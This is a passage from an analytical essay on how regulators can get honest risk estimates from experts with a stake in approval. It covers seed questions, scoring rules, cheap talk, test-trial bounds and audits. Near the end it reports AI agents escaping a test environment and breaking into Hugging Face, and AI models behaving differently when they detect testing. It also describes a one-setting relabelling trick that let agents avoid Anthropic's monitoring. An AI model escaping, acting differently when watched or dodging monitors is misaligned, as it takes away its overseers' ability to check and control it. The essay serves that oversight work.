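With ten seed questions, the test would miss such an expert about six times in seven. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* gives 8 to 15 as the typical number. Hanea and Nane want at least 15 in a workshop of a day or more, with no more than 35 target questions, but this is based on experience rather than studies of fatigue. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions is a reasonable day's work, though other analysts say they have asked many more. At 20 a day, experts would spend two days on 40 seed questions before reaching the target questions.

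Williams and colleagues cite a much more discouraging calculation by Bolger and Rowe, who found that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, more than any panel will make. But 0.1 is a fairly small difference, and a regulator may only need to detect large ones, which would take fewer judgments.

The last column of the table shows why the size of the bias matters. Suppose that an unbiased expert's medians would be within a factor of ten of the truth 90% of the time, and that her errors are lognormal. If she halves all her estimates, about 70% of true values will be above her medians. If she divides them by ten, 95% will be. An analyst with ten seeds could therefore usually detect a tenfold understatement like the safeguard team's, but could not expect to detect a twofold one. Even the tenfold understatement would be detectable only if the optimism is as strong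 on the seeds as on the target.

Testing every expert for bias raises the chance of a false alarm. On a panel of ten unbiased experts who each answer 20 seed questions, the chance of flagging at least one is about 19% if their errors are independent. It would be safer to decide beforehand to test only the experts with a stake in the answer, and to use the others for comparison.

All these figures assume that the seeds are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that this is often implausible, because analysts usually take the seeds from the same measurement campaign as the targets. The paper shows that when seeds are positively dependent, the standard accuracy score rejects well-calibrated experts too often.

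The direction test has the same weakness. In an extreme case, 20 seeds come from four test campaigns, and all five results in each campaign fall on the same side of the expert's medians because of a shared condition such as cold weather. The 20 seeds then provide only four independent results. Even if the expert is unbiased, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four campaigns fall above her medians, which would put at least 15 of the 20 values above them. The seeds closest to a particular safeguard are likely to come from the same few tests, so an analyst may have to give up some relevance to get more independent answers.

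### Seeds about the expert's own measures

If an expert is optimistic only about her own work, the seed questions must be about that work. They could draw on unpublished test results for her earlier safety measures. Suppose a customer ran 500 trials of the team's previous safeguard and has not released the results. The analyst could ask the designers how many trials set off a false alarm, how many valves needed a second signal and how long the slowest response took. The designers would have a reputation to protect and might be as attached to the older safeguard as to the new one.

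Another source of seed questions is incident counts that are due soon, such as how many unplanned shutdowns the team's equipment will cause in the next quarter. Nobody can look up these answers. The analyst must make sure the counts arrive before the regulator decides. Otherwise, a builder could give an optimistic forecast, win approval and explain the error afterwards.

Matched questions about an expert's own measure and a rival's would help separate the effect of the expert's stake from general optimism. Suppose an engineer estimates failure counts in 20 questions about her firm's equipment and 20 similar questions about a competitor's. The true count is above her median estimate in 16 cases for her own firm and 10 for the competitor. If she were optimistic in general, both numbers should be high. Knowing her own equipment better should make her errors about it smaller, but those errors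 should not be mostly in one direction.

That comparison needs many seed questions. Even with 40 independent questions, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance nearly 5% of the time if her medians were equally good for both firms. The result would be more convincing if the competitor's engineers answered the same 40 questions and were optimistic about their own equipment but not about hers. Unusually difficult questions about one firm's equipment could not easily explain that pattern, since they would tend to make both groups underestimate the same firm's failures.

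Seed questions like these detect sincere optimism better than deliberate understatement. A builder who overrates her designs will probably overrate the previous one too, and she won't know to correct her answer. But if she deliberately understates the risk in the target question, she still has good reason to be honest about next quarter's shutdowns, because everyone will see the count in a few months.

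Failing a seed test is much more informative than passing one, because a liar can pass by answering the seed questions honestly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a builder is understating risks tenfold, with sincere optimism and lying equally likely explanations. The builder answers ten independent seed questions about her own earlier work. A sincere optimist fails the direction test 91% of the time, while a liar, like an unbiased expert, fails only 1% of the time. If the builder fails, the regulator should be about 98% sure that she is understating the risk. If she passes, the probability falls only to about 35%.

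### Why such seeds are hard to find

Most teams have too few past cases to test for optimism this way. A firm may have built two earlier safeguards, and a new kind of measure has no predecessor. Asking ten questions about each earlier safeguard would produce 20 seeds, but the answers would depend on one another. A regulator could pool many teams' answers to see whether builders in general are optimistic, but this would not show whether a particular builder is.

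Insiders also tend to know the answers to seed questions, and a designer who ran the tests on her previous safeguard will often know the exact values. If she wrote them down, she would do badly, because the Cooke model penalises exact answers, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also points out. With 20 seeds, an expert whose medians were all exactly right would have every true value in the same bin and get a calibration score of about 0.0000005.

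A dishonest insider could do much better. If she knew all 20 answers, she could choose her quantiles so that one true value was just below her lowest quantile, one was just above her highest, and the other 18 were split evenly around her medians. She would score 1 for accuracy, and her ranges could be very narrow, which would also give her a high information score. The direction test would show no bias, since half of the true values would be above her medians. The analyst therefore needs seed questions about results that someone else collected and the expert has never seen, or about events that have not happened yet.

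The most serious difficulty is that rare failures make poor seed questions. Suppose the analyst asks how many of 50 similar safeguards failed last year. The chance of no failures is about 61% if each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing, and about 95% if each has a 0.1% chance. Zero failures is more likely than not in both cases, so an expert who believes 0.1% and one who believes 1% would both give zero as their median. The analyst usually couldn't tell from the result which of them was right.

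Counts this small don't fit the Cooke model well either, because it treats every quantity as continuous, with three different quantiles. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number she can give as her 5% quantile is zero, which would imply a one-in-20 chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. When experts give 0% as the lower quantile for a very small percentage, analysts usually add a tiny amount, such as 0.00000001, to make the calculation work. This adjustment is harmless for one answer, but a questionnaire full of rare failures would need it for almost every answer.

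In practice, the seed questions have to be about more common events, such as false alarms, stuck valves and near misses. An engineer who is realistic about these may still underestimate the chance that the whole safeguard will fail. She sees stuck valves every month and has learned how often they happen, but she may never have seen the whole safeguard fail.

### The nearest study so far

We found no study that scored experts with a stake in the answer on seed questions about their own safety measures. The closest is by Williams and colleagues, who were planning a clinical trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The trial would assess whether the new test could detect the disease at a patient's first visit, six months before the existing test could. To work out how many patients the trial needed, they asked three specialists to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that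 the new test would be positive for a patient whom the existing test had missed.

All three had helped to develop and study the new test, and two had worked directly on the grant application for the trial. They also answered seed questions, so people with a stake in the result have done so at least once, and this caused no evident difficulty.

However, Williams and colleagues wanted to compare ways of combining experts' answers, not to measure the effect of a stake. The panel had no disinterested specialists, so even if the three had made one-sided errors, nobody could have known whether neurologists without a stake would have made the same ones. Three people are also too few to draw conclusions about inventors in general.

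Some existing panels would allow a first comparison. For example, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* lists eight experts, including employees of the steelmakers AK Steel and Nucor and academics from Michigan and Cambridge. An analyst could take many such panels, record who employed each expert, and count how often the true value was worse for the industry than each group's median estimates. This would take little work, because Cooke and Goossens have released the data from their panels. But most of the seed questions would be about the field in general, so the comparison would mainly measure differences in outlook.

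To gauge optimism about one's own safety measures, a researcher would need unpublished results on equipment from competing firms. Few researchers have these, but a safety regulator might have them in confidential reports on the equipment it licenses. Hanea and Nane mention a similar possible source of seeds, confidential government reports on *Salmonella* outbreaks in Dutch provinces. The regulator could put matched questions to each applicant's engineers before publishing the results. The firms would have to agree, and the engineers would need to be confident that a poor score would not count against their application. Otherwise, they would have a new reason to distort their answers.

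## Can payment rules make an interested expert honest?

An expert can answer the seed questions honestly and bias only her answer to the target question, because she faces no penalty if that answer is wrong. A regulator could change this by paying her according to how well that answer matches the outcome. The payment should follow a proper scoring rule, which, like the Cooke model's performance weights, is meant to make reporting her true beliefs the best strategy when she has nothing else at stake. An interested expert does have something else at stake, so the payment must be large enough to outweigh it, and for a valuable approval nobody could pay that much.

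### Why honesty pays when nothing else is at stake

The Brier score, which Benjamin and colleagues used to grade the trial investigators, is a proper scoring rule. If an expert reports a probability r for a single event, her penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. When she really believes the probability is p, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

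The expert cannot change the second term on the right. The first is zero if she reports r = p and positive if she reports anything else, so she does best by telling the truth. Suppose a regulator pays her $10,000 minus $10,000 times the penalty. If she believes a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing and says so, she expects to receive $9,525.

The squares are essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the expert would expect to lose p + r(1 − 2p), which is smallest at r = 0 whenever p is below 50%. An expert who believed the risk of failure was 5% would do best by reporting that failure was impossible, even if she had no stake in the answer.

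The proof also assumes that she values every dollar equally. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that some risk-averse people will report nearly equal probabilities for all outcomes, while some risk-seeking people will report probabilities close to 0 or 1. A risk-averse expert who believes 5% will therefore report a higher probability, because this makes her payment depend less on whether the event happens. Small payments reduce the problem. So does paying her in tickets for a lottery with a fixed prize, since twice as many tickets double her chance of winning.

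Even a perfect payment rule only gets an expert to report what she believes. A builder who believes the risk is 0.1% will report 0.1%. Payment might make her look harder for faults, but the paid forecasters in METR's coding trial were still badly wrong.

### How a stake changes the best report

Now suppose that the regulator multiplies the penalty by k dollars, and that each unit of reported risk costs the expert b dollars, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Her expected loss is

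k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + br

To find the report that minimises it, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

2k(r − p) + b = 0, so r = p − b/(2k)

If this is negative, she reports zero.

If k is $10,000 and her bonus falls by $4 for each percentage point of risk she reports, then b is $400, because one unit is 100 percentage points. She therefore reports 2 points less than she believes, or 3% instead of 5%. If the bonus falls by $10 a point, she reports zero. These small stakes have a large effect because the expected penalty for shading grows with the square of the gap between her report and her belief. Shading by one point costs her only $1 in expectation, and a tenth of a point costs one cent.

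An analyst who knew b and k could correct the expert's report by adding b/(2k), since the shift is the same whatever the expert believes. But b includes things like her standing with her manager, which nobody can price. The correction also fails once the stake is large enough to push reports to zero, because the analyst then can't tell an expert who believes the risk is 1% from one who believes it is 5%.

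### A million-dollar approval

Regulators often approve a safeguard if its estimated risk is below some threshold, so the stake arrives all at once. Suppose the expert believes 5%, approval requires a report of 1%, and approval is worth $1 million to her. With k still at $10,000, the lie costs her

k(0.05 − 0.01)² = $10,000 × 0.0016 = $16

in expectation. To make the lie unprofitable, the regulator has to raise k until the expected cost is at least as large as the stake. The table shows how high k must go.

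| True belief | Report needed for approval | Value of approval to the expert | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $5,000 | $3.1 million |
| 5% | 1% | $1 million | $625 million |
| 1% | 0.1% | $1 million | $12.3 billion |

The last row uses the beliefs and threshold from the earlier safeguard team example. Rarer failures need bigger penalties because the absolute gap between the honest and dishonest reports is smaller, even when the ratio between them is larger.

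At k = $625 million, an expert who honestly reported 5% would owe about $564 million if the safeguard failed. Few honest people would agree to that. If her company has only $20 million, it loses everything after a failure whether she reported 5% or 1%. If the safeguard doesn't fail, the company owes $1.56 million for the honest report and only $62,500 for the dishonest one. Limited liability therefore makes the scoring rule reward lying, even before counting the benefit of approval. Setting k at $20 million would keep the largest possible fine within the company's means, but lying would then raise the expected fine by only $32,000.

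The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, helps somewhat. It charges k times −ln(r) if the event happens and k times −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, which punishes a very low report much more heavily when the event occurs. In the million-dollar case, k needs to be about $24 million. But a failure would cost the honest expert about $73 million and the dishonest one about $112 million, and either loss would still bankrupt the same company.

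Penalties are even less effective because the people who wrote the estimate may leave long before the first failure. Reducing the expert's stake, for instance by changing who pays an auditor, would usually be easier than raising the penalty.

### A stake in the event itself

The expert may care about whether the failure happens, as well as about what she reports. This distorts a scored report even if nobody will use it. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that an expert's stated probabilities can depend on her utilities through such outside stakes as well as through the payments for her answers.

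Suppose she owns shares in the plant, and a failure would leave her so much poorer that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her. The penalty after a failure then counts double, so she minimises 2p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which gives r = 2p/(1 + p). If she believes 5%, she reports 9.5%. She accepts a slightly larger penalty if the plant doesn't fail in exchange for a smaller one if it does, which makes the scoring rule a form of insurance for her.

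The opposite happens if the company paying her might not survive a failure. If there is a 50% chance that it couldn't pay her after a failure, she does best by reporting 2.6%. In both examples, she knows exactly what she believes and has no preference between approval and refusal.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed keeping payments small so that people would treat each dollar alike. Small payments counter ordinary risk aversion, but they don't help when the expert has a stake in the failure, because the value to her of even one dollar then depends on whether the failure happens. Lottery tickets have the same weakness if the prize would be worth more to her after a failure. The analyst therefore needs an expert whose wealth doesn't depend on the event, or needs to know her finances well enough to correct for the distortion.

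### When a refusal hides the outcome

Scoring a report requires an outcome. If the expert reports 5% and the regulator refuses the safeguard, nobody will see whether it would have failed. If she is paid her fee only when there is an outcome to score, she loses both the fee and the approval by reporting honestly. A lie that the scoring rule was supposed to penalize by $16 would then earn her about $9,500.

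The problem remains even when the expert doesn't care what the regulator chooses. Suppose the regulator must install one of two safeguards and will take the one with the lower reported risk. The expert believes that safeguard A has a 40% chance of failing in its lifetime and safeguard B a 95% chance. If she reports honestly, the regulator installs A, and she expects to earn $7,600 under the $10,000 rule. If she instead reports 99% for A and 95% for B, the regulator installs B, and she expects to earn $9,525. She earns more by steering the regulator to the worse safeguard because she can predict more reliably whether B will fail.

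Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They found scoring rules that remove a single expert's incentive to lie about which option is best. For a market in which experts take turns revising a shared forecast, they proved that no scoring rule gives every expert a reason to be honest on her turn.

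Later researchers avoided this problem by making the decision partly random. The regulator might install the better-looking safeguard 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time, then divide the expert's score by the probability of the choice it made. A score on the unlikely option is multiplied by 100, which offsets how rarely that option is chosen. On average she earns the sum of her scores on both options, whichever one the regulator prefers, so she gains nothing by steering the decision.

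A safety regulator would find this hard to defend, because one time in a hundred it would have to install a safeguard it believed was dangerous. On those occasions, the expert's largest penalty would also rise from $10,000 to $1 million. The regulator could perhaps send refused designs to a test site where a failure would hurt nobody, if the test conditions were realistic enough.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a decision market in which forecasters trade securities and can expect the same payoffs as under the scoring rules. Trading may be more familiar to participants, but a builder who stands to gain a million dollars from approval could still afford to lose thousands moving the price.

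### Advice with no payment attached

Regulators don't apply a scoring rule to most of the risk estimates they receive. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from such messages when they come from a better-informed adviser who wants a somewhat different decision.

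The standard example uses a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Say that it measures how far a plant should rely on a new safeguard. The builder knows the right level, θ, and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses a level a and loses (θ − a)². The builder loses (θ + b − a)², so she always wants reliance to be b higher than it should be. (This b is a distance on the scale, not a number of dollars.)

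She cannot convey θ exactly. If the regulator believed her exact figures, she would add b to each one. If the regulator then learned to subtract b, she would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that at best she can report which of several intervals contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

With two intervals, "weak" and "strong", the regulator responds to each word by choosing the midpoint of its interval. A builder on the boundary t must be indifferent between the two words, so her preferred level, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints t/2 and (1 + t)/2. This gives t = ½ − 2b.

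*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case b = 0.1. The boundary between "weak" and "strong" is at 0.3, and the regulator chooses 0.15 after hearing "weak" and 0.65 after hearing "strong". A builder whose safeguard deserves 0.2 would like the regulator to choose 0.3, but she still says "weak", since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The coarse vocabulary keeps her honest because she cannot exaggerate by a small amount. The regulator's expected squared error is 37% of what it would be with no advice.

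The boundary falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at b = 0.25. At that bias or higher, the builder would say "strong" whatever she knew, so the regulator should ignore her.

Blume and colleagues found that this limit depends on messages arriving as sent. If some arrive garbled, the regulator reacts to each one more cautiously, and some communication becomes possible for a bias of up to 0.5. At b = 0.1, garbling one message in 126 reduces the regulator's expected error slightly, from 37% to 36% of what it would be without advice. These results assume ideally rational players, and a regulator seems unlikely to garble messages deliberately because of them.

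A builder has a more extreme interest than any of these if she wants approval no matter how dangerous the safeguard is. Her preferred decision doesn't depend on the truth, so in theory her unsupported word should carry no information, provided the regulator fully understands her incentives. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, points out that experiments often fit a different model, in which people start with a naive picture of each other and reason only a few steps beyond it. In that model, talk can influence a listener even when the two sides want opposite things, so a regulator could be misled by a statement it should have ignored.

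### Rival parties with evidence

A builder can also show test records instead of describing them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes theories of cheap talk from those of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Disclosure can work much better than cheap talk because a regulator can draw conclusions from what the builder leaves out.

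Suppose a builder's tests are equally likely to have found 0, 5 or 10 failures per 1,000 trials, and the regulator knows the builder has the results. If the regulator assumed an average of 5 for builders who stayed silent, those with 0 would show their results. The average among silent builders would then be 7.5, so those with 5 would show theirs too. Only builders with 10 would have any reason to stay silent, and the regulator would know that.

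Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this reasoning works and when competition between interested parties can replace it. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, one interested party may be enough to bring out the relevant information. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding rivals does not generally bring it all out. It can if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

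A new safeguard often doesn't meet these conditions. Its builder may have run no tests, so her silence doesn't necessarily mean she is hiding bad results. Her competitor may want the approval refused but have no access to her test logs. And if both firms use the same sensor, neither gains by revealing that it fails in cold weather. A regulator could help by requiring every applicant to register its tests in advance and opening the results to a rival or a local residents' group, though the builder might still choose not to run a test she expected the safeguard to fail.

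### Scoring answers nobody can check

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody will ever learn the true answer. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other respondents will answer. She earns points for accurate predictions, and more points if her own answer is more common than people predicted. The second part of the score is

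ln(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean.

Suppose 100 engineers say whether they have ever left a known fault out of a safety report, and predict how the group will answer. If 30% say yes and 70% say no, but the average predictions were 20% and 80%, each "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. An engineer who has left out a fault has some evidence that others do it too, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that answering honestly gives her the highest expected score if the group is large, everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, and the others are honest.

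John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012) by emailing an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists in the US, of whom 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices and how many of their colleagues had. A randomly chosen group was told that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by Prelec's method.

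| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early because the result looked good | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the incentive raised admissions for some practices, but it is less clear that the formula itself caused the increase. The psychologists did not have to understand the scoring, and hearing that a published method could reward truthfulness may have been enough to make them more candid. The study also had no independent records showing how many had falsified data. The only money at stake was a charitable donation, which is very different from an approval worth a million dollars.

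The method also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, because it compares answers only with predictions about other answers, not with actual outcomes. Suppose all 20 members of a safety team say that their safeguard has a 0.1% chance of failing, and all predict that their colleagues will say the same. Each earns ln(1/1), which is zero, whether the true figure is 0.1% or 5%. They also earn zero whether they sincerely believe the 0.1% figure or have all privately settled on it because it is convenient.

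Adding outsiders to the survey would reveal a disagreement between the groups, and the formula would favour whichever answer was more common than people had predicted. This could identify the better-informed group if the groups disagreed because they had seen different evidence. But if they disagreed because only one group needed the approval, there is no reason to expect the favoured answer to be closer to the safeguard's real failure rate.

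## What independent tests and audits can detect

A regulator can have someone test the safeguard instead of asking more people for their opinions. Tests, audits, reviews and estimates are independent checks if the people who make them do not share the respondent's stake. Different checks can contradict different claims. A reviewer can find a hole in the team's argument without showing that the safeguard fails more often than the team claims. Even if a tester sees no failures, the argument may still be unsound.

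### Four ways to check one estimate

Suppose the safeguard team sends the regulator a report in which it estimates a 0.1% chance of failure per year. The regulator could ask someone to re-read the argument, make a second estimate or test the safeguard, or it could wait to see whether the safeguard fails.

| Check | What it can contradict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the argument | A step that doesn't follow, or a claim with no evidence behind it | False data, or a type of failure the report leaves out |
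| Second estimate | The team's judgment of the evidence | An error in evidence that both estimates rely on |
| Direct test | A claim about how the safeguard performs in the test conditions | Failures in other conditions, or failures too rare to appear |
| Comparison with outcomes | The estimate itself | Optimism about a rare failure, often for decades |

Re-reading the analysis is usually the least expensive check. A reviewer might notice that the team treated two valves as independent when both run on the same power supply. The regulator would then know that the team's 0.1% estimate lacks support, but not what the right figure is. A conclusion can also still be justified when some of the claims supporting it are weak. METR (2026) reviewed an argument by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that one model posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but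 found several of the supporting claims weak.

If a second estimate differs from the first, the regulator still needs a way to choose between them. If the two agree, the agreement is stronger evidence when the second person could easily have reached a different answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a case from November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An Anthropic co-founder replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he was responding to METR's report, and METR had used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate estimates would be.

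Outcomes are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they may come too late. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment at the AI developer OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders had not meaningfully examined the controls that failed.

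### How many clean trials an estimate needs

Testers can create the dangerous conditions a safeguard is meant to handle instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose the safeguard has to act about ten times a year. The team's estimate of a 0.1% chance of failure per year then implies that it fails about once in every 10,000 times it has to act, while the outsider's estimate of 1% implies about once in every 1,000.

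If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Supporting an estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At 50 trials a day, testers would need 60 days to rule out a risk higher than the outsider's figure and 600 days to support the team's. Testing is still far faster than waiting for the roughly 3,000 years without an incident that the same evidence would otherwise require.

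After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 in 100. A team that presents those trials as proof of a 1 in 10,000 rate has run only a hundredth of the trials it needs.

Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so supporting 1 in 10,000 takes 47,000 trials, and with two failures it takes 63,000. This gives a builder a reason to discard a bad run and start again. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 trials has only a 5% chance of having no failures, but a builder who runs 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the regulator. The regulator therefore needs to know about every trial, including those before the last redesign.

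Good safeguards can also fail the test. One that fails at exactly the claimed rate of once in 10,000 demands has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. A regulator could ask for fewer trials by combining the results with its existing beliefs about similar equipment, but it would then have to defend those beliefs.

### Why the true risk can exceed the bound

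The 3/n bound assumes that the trials resemble real demands. Suppose all 30,000 took place in warm weather, and 5% of real demands come in freezing weather. The trials provide no direct evidence about the cold, so the safeguard could fail every time it freezes. If c is the share of demands that come in untested conditions, the bound becomes

(1 − c) × 3/n + c

which in this case is just over 5%, or 500 times the figure the team wanted to support. More trials in warm weather would barely change it. The team could argue that cold doesn't matter, but the regulator would then be relying on the argument rather than the test.

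Tests of AI systems can be unrepresentative in an unusual way, because a system may detect the test and behave differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who warned that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Timing can also make tests unrepresentative. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded work, so it has a stake in this conclusion. Its point about timing is still sound, because a test of the finished model doesn't cover the versions that the company used earlier.

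Even a representative test can miss a weakness that an adaptive attacker, who sees what the safeguard stops and tries something else, can find. Suppose the safeguard fails in one situation out of 100,000. A test of 30,000 randomly chosen situations would miss that failure about 74% of the time. An attacker who found it could keep using it, and the safeguard would then fail against that attacker almost every time. An attacker can also succeed through persistence alone. Someone who has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, and can make 10,000 attempts without being stopped, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

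For such threats, a few days with a skilled attacker may reveal more than thousands of random trials. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and let it avoid monitoring entirely. A random sample of ordinary activity might never have included that change. But if the employee had found nothing, no formula like 3/n could have turned three weeks of failed attacks into a probability, because the next attacker might be more skilled or have a different idea.

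The bound also fails when many trials share a cause of failure. Suppose one safeguard in 100 is made with a faulty seal that stops it working. If testers run all 30,000 trials on one unit, there is a 99% chance that its seal is sound, and they will learn almost nothing about the others. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 units have the fault, they would have to examine about 30,000.

Shared causes also mean that failure probabilities from separate tests can't simply be multiplied, because multiplying them assumes the parts fail independently. For example, a team could test two backup valves 300 times each, bound each one's failure probability at 1 in 100, and multiply to get 1 in 10,000 for both failing together. If each valve fails once in 100 demands and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000. The team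 would have run 29,400 fewer trials than testing the pair together requires, but its estimate of the risk would be too low by a factor of about 11.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Most regulators rely on an outside auditor or laboratory for tests, and the applicant often chooses and pays the tester. An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how this arrangement affects the results.

Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, in which 233 of 473 plants were randomly selected for a new system and the rest stayed under the old one. In the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central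 fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when in fact 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

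Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about the effect of a stake than the surveys of toxicologists. Some auditors also worked under both systems, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so differences in auditors' general outlook on pollution can't explain it.

However, the experiment changed several things at once, so a regulator can't tell from it which one to copy. Paying auditors from a central fund removed their reason to please the plant, and repeated measurements made lying riskier. The accuracy bonus also rewarded readings that an engineer could check by measuring the chimney again within weeks, an advantage that a bonus for the safeguard team would lack.

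A regulator could repeat some of a laboratory's safeguard tests, but a small repeat reliably catches only large errors. Suppose a laboratory reports 30,000 trials without a failure, claims a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the regulator repeats 300 trials. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the regulator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it is 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times the claimed limit, the chance is only 26%. Inspecting recordings of randomly chosen original trials would be a better way to catch a laboratory that never ran the trials it reported.

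### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators let many large banks use internal models to estimate their own risks, and a bank that reports lower risk can hold less capital. A bank therefore has a larger stake in a low estimate when it is short of capital. Outcomes are also frequent enough to test whether banks' estimates change with that stake.

One common estimate is value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the estimates are correct, losses should exceed them on two or three days out of 250. The chance of ten or more such days is about 0.03% if days are independent. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often banks' trading losses exceeded the value at risk they had reported. This happened substantially more often in the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell. Under-reporting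 was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain.

A market crash could produce some of this pattern without deliberate under-reporting, since it uses up capital and also makes risk estimates based on calmer periods too low. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the stepped penalties in the international Basel rules. A bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its reported risk, and the multiple is 3 after up to four excess losses in a year but 3.4 after five. The benefit of under-reporting therefore changes abruptly at certain counts, while market conditions do not. The banks' behaviour at those counts supported the explanation that they were trying to save capital.

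Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates without waiting for losses. Several banks often share a large loan, and each estimates the probability that the borrower will default. If one bank estimates 2% and another 3%, the borrower's actual risk cannot explain the difference, because the borrower is the same. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. This pattern remained after Plosser and Santos accounted for each bank's usual tendency to estimate high or low, so it did not arise just because cautious banks held more capital. Across a portfolio, the differences in estimated default probability reached one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

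These shared loans work like seed questions, except that nobody has to know the answers. Similarly, when rival firms buy the same sensor, a safety regulator could ask each firm how often it fails and check whether firms closer to the approval threshold give lower figures. This would avoid the shortage of past cases that makes ordinary seed questions hard to find, and no firm would have to reveal test results on its own designs. The comparison would measure only differences between firms, so if every firm needed a low figure equally badly, their answers could agree and all be too low. A difference might also reflect what a firm knows about how the sensor behaves in its own equipment.

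### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

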